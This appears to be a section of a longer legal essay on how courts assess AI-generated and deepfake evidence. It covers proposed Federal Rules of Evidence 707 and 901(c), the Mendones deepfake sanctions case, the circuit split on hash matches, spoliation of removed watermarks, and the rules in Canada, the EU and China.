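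Suppose a manager runs a file through a checking tool, prints the words "watermark detected" and brings the page to court, knowing nothing about how the tool works. Judge Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a party offers AI output without an expert. His committee, which proposes changes to the federal rules, drafted Rule 707 to apply Rule 702's reliability test to such output.

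The committee published a first version of the rule in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). The May 2026 revision would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system, but in exceptional circumstances would accept other proof, such as validation studies. Its broad definition of AI would probably cover a neural network that reads a watermark, but not a signature check. The draft note tells judges to consider whether independent evaluators and the opposing party had access to the system, so a developer that kept its detector secret would be at a disadvantage.

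The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Other commenters saw no problem to solve yet. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice called the rule too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the first version would have encouraged unreliable evidence. A rule for AI output presented without an expert could seem to permit parties to omit one, though the revised draft reduces that danger by normally requiring an expert.

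Under draft Rule 901(c), which covers deepfakes, a party who says that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness's word would not ordinarily be enough at that point, since an honest witness can mistake a good fake for the real thing. The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains that under a similar proposal by Maura Grossman and the retired judge Paul Grimm, the party offering the item could respond with metadata, a record of who had held the file, or expert testimony. Content Credentials could be useful there.

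The main argument against adopting the rule now is that few judges have needed it. Fifteen of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey early in 2026 had seen a party challenge a recording or photograph as a deepfake. Starling Lab (2026) summarises a talk by Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, who has argued since 2020 that courts already have enough tools.

The law professor Delfino (2025) answers that witnesses and metadata checks may fail to catch AI manipulation. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, adds that the survey could count only the fakes that somebody questioned. One judge in the survey described a person in Texas whom federal prosecutors had indicted on fabricated recordings from an informant. Prosecutors dropped the case, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has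 established that the informant used AI, but the case shows that a false recording can lead to an indictment before anyone tests it.

Neither rule is in force. In May 2026 the committee held both back for further study, and on 15 October it heard from technologists in Boston. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said she did not expect science to provide a way to detect AI images, and that watermarking systems would never be completely reliable. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 was more than three years away at the earliest.

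Keeping Rule 901(c) in reserve makes little difference at the first step, because most federal courts already reject unsupported claims that an item is a deepfake, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*. It does disadvantage a party who has real evidence of fabrication, because under the current Rule 901 the judge may still have to let the jury see the item.

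### Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield

A California case shows how a judge can identify a deepfake without any of the signals designed to reveal one. In March 2025 the plaintiffs in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* asked for judgment without a trial and attached videos, photographs and messages as exhibits. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes at length from the order that followed.

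Judge Victoria Kolakowski of the state's Superior Court was suspicious of nine exhibits. Two videos seemed to show a witness named Geri Haas, who also appeared in a third, apparently genuine video. The judge found that the two differed from the third in accent, rhythm, gestures and expression. In the suspect videos, the mouth did not match the words and the picture looped. In another exhibit, someone had pasted a man in colour into a black-and-white doorbell camera picture. According to EDRM, a legal technology group, the judge's suspicions grew at a hearing in June, when the plaintiff Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses had died or that she could not reach them.

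Metadata was supporting evidence. Mendones tried to shift the blame for one video to Haas. According to the file's metadata, the video was recorded on an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. The judge pointed out that Apple's built-in AI features arrived only with iOS 18 and needed a much newer phone.

That point is weaker than the comparison of the videos. The judge qualified it with "assuming the veracity of the metadata", because anyone can edit unsigned fields. Even accurate metadata would not exclude every explanation, since an old phone can film a screen that is playing a fake. But the metadata did undermine one account of how the video came to exist. A judge can use it that way without knowing whether it is accurate, because the party relying on the file has to account for its metadata either way.

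In September the judge ended the plaintiffs' case with a terminating sanction because they had intentionally submitted false evidence. She declined to refer them for prosecution, calling that "simultaneously too severe and not sufficiently remedial". She had doubts about other exhibits but lacked the time, money and expertise to have them analysed. Better fakes would have passed a visual inspection, so a free, reliable check for Content Credentials or a watermark could have helped a court in her position.

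Mitchell, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, finds that the few other rulings on alleged deepfakes are strikingly inconsistent.

### May police rely on a hash match?

Federal appeals courts have closely examined one signal, a software match between a user's file and a known image of child abuse. The provider reports the match to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the report to the police. The courts disagree on whether an officer may then open the file without a warrant.

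The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a private person has already searched something, police may repeat that search without a warrant but may not go further. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), courier staff had opened a damaged parcel and found bags of white powder. The Supreme Court allowed federal agents to look again and to test the powder, since the test could reveal only whether it was cocaine. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), employees of a company had opened a misdelivered parcel of films and read the suggestive labels. FBI agents needed a warrant to watch the films because nobody had watched them yet.

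| Case | Could police open the file without a warrant? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Reddick* (Fifth Circuit, 2018) | Yes | Opening the file only confirmed what Microsoft's PhotoDNA match had indicated, like the test of the powder |
| *Miller* (Sixth Circuit, 2020) | Yes | Google's matching was so accurate that the officer could be virtually certain what he would see |
| *Wilson* (Ninth Circuit, 2021) | No | Nobody at Google had opened Wilson's attachments, and the agent learned more by looking |
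| *Maher* (Second Circuit, 2024) | No, but prosecutors kept the evidence | A match is not the same as a person viewing the file, though the police had acted in good faith |

Courts disagree mostly about whether a reliable inference about a picture counts as having seen it, rather than about whether hashes work. In *Miller* the defendant had not challenged a finding that Google's matching was almost perfectly accurate, and the judges in *Maher* accepted that a match might well justify a warrant. The Ninth Circuit thought such an inference did not count as seeing the picture, and that Wilson kept his privacy in his own files even though a Google employee had once viewed another copy of the image. A year earlier, a California appeals court had upheld the same search in the state's separate prosecution of Wilson.

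*Wilson* and *Maher* have the better rule because it burdens police little and lets a judge ask what kind of match they have. Police with a good match can usually get a warrant quickly. The reasoning in *Miller* depends on a person having looked at the listed image and on false matches being extremely rare, and neither is true of every system. StopNCII's list has no such human check, and a loose threshold can make most matches false. A court that followed *Miller* should therefore refuse to extend it to a loose match or an unchecked list. A defendant could also cite LinkedIn's low confirmation rate to dispute that a match is nearly certain to be correct.

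The Supreme Court does not seem to have resolved the split, so an officer in Texas may open a file that an officer in California may not.

### What a missing signal can prove

Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the evidence committee, proposed in September 2026 a list of facts that could support a first showing of fabrication under Rule 901(c). According to Brinsa, the list includes missing or unusual metadata, inconsistent timestamps, a missing original when a party offers only a copy, and gaps in the record of who held the file.

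Missing metadata should count for very little if the file has been on social media. Using the illustrative figures from earlier, it would lower a judge's estimate of the probability that a video was AI-made from 5% to only 4.6%.

A missing original can be much stronger evidence of fabrication than missing metadata in a downloaded copy. Suppose a party says he filmed a video on his own phone last month, and that 95% of honest people could produce the original file but only 20% of forgers could produce something that passed for one. Failing to produce it multiplies the odds of fabrication by 0.80/0.05, or 16, which raises a 5% probability to about 46%. These numbers are invented, but the difference in strength is real, because the platform controls whether a downloaded copy keeps its metadata, while the person who filmed the event controls the original.

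Grossman similarly suggests that judges ask whether the evidence is too good to be true, whether the original or the device is missing, and whether the explanation for that is complicated or implausible, Thomson Reuters reports. An activist who stripped the metadata to protect the people in a video has a plausible explanation, and a judge should hear it before drawing a conclusion.

A proposal in the National Law Review would presume that images are authentic if they have clear metadata, a documented history and an expert's support. If applied to unsigned metadata, this rule would help forgers, who can type in whatever they like. It would also deny the presumption to witnesses whose footage survives only on a platform, through no fault of their own.

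When a mark is missing, developers' logs of their output could supply some of the evidence. Government Technology describes Hany Farid's idea that a court could ask each company whether a picture was in its log. A yes would be strong evidence, but a no would at most rule out the company that gave it.

### When someone removed the mark on purpose

Deliberate removal can show what a person intended. If the user in the example claimed that the false confession was an obvious joke, proof that he had erased the logo would badly damage that defence. Proof that a stranger had cropped out an "AI-generated" notice before reposting a clip would show that the stranger knew it was fake. Even a failed attempt can show intent, since somebody who buys a watermark remover that strips only metadata has shown the same intention as somebody who buys one that works.

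The victim has to prove that a person, not a platform, removed the mark. A payment to a removal site, the user's browsing history, or a marked copy left on the user's laptop would be good evidence. A blur where the logo used to be would also support the claim. A missing watermark would not support it on its own, because ordinary AI editing can destroy a watermark.

The rules on destroying evidence apply more narrowly. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) covers electronic information that a party should have kept for a lawsuit but lost because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve it, and that cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order what is needed to repair the harm. Only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the information may the judge end the case or tell jurors to presume that the information was unfavourable to the party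 that lost it.

*Jones v. Riot Hospitality Group* (2024) met this test, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a claim after the plaintiff had deliberately deleted text messages and coordinated with witnesses who did the same. The judges said courts could infer intent from the timing of a deletion, the active steps taken to delete, and what the person chose to keep.

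Under this rule, the user who erased the marks before posting would probably argue that he had no reason to expect a lawsuit at the time. If he still had the generator's marked file when the woman's lawyer wrote to him, and then deleted it, the judge could well tell the jury to assume that the file would have hurt his case. If the developer had kept a copy of the manifest, the information would not be lost, so Rule 37(e) would not apply.

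A platform that strips metadata from every upload doesn't do so to hurt a particular litigant. But once it expects to be a party to a lawsuit, it has a duty to preserve relevant records. If it then lets its systems delete the original upload or the account's IP records, a judge can order it to repair the harm, but can presume that the lost records were unfavorable to the platform only with proof of intent. The duty to preserve falls mainly on parties, so someone who plans to sue only the user should quickly ask a court to order the platform to keep its records.

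### Canada, the EU and China

Canada's test closely resembles the American one. Under the Canada Evidence Act, a party offering an electronic document needs evidence capable of supporting a finding that the document is what it purports to be. The party must also show that the system that stored it was sound, though the Act presumes this in some cases, such as when the computer was working properly.

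According to *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026), the Council's non-binding guidance tells judges not to accept a claim of fakery just because deepfake technology exists, but also not to brush it aside. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that the technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated. This is essentially the first step of draft Rule 901(c), which the court reached without a new rule. *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canadian lawyers expect more fakes in court and more false accusations of fakery.

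EU law gives some signatures a weight that American law does not. Under the eIDAS Regulation, a court must presume that data carrying a "qualified" electronic seal, one from an officially supervised provider, is unchanged and came from the named source. The other side can rebut this presumption. A court cannot reject an ordinary seal merely because it is electronic or unqualified, but an ordinary seal creates no presumption. Most Content Credentials probably count as ordinary seals. Even a qualified seal on Nikon's picture of a pug flying an aeroplane would have created a presumption only about the picture's source and integrity, not about whether the scene was real.

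China's Supreme People's Court issued rules for online litigation in 2021 that cover files recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. If a file still matches its record, a judge may find that nobody has tampered with it since it was recorded. If the other side gives reasons to doubt that the file was genuine before then, the judge has to examine that separately.
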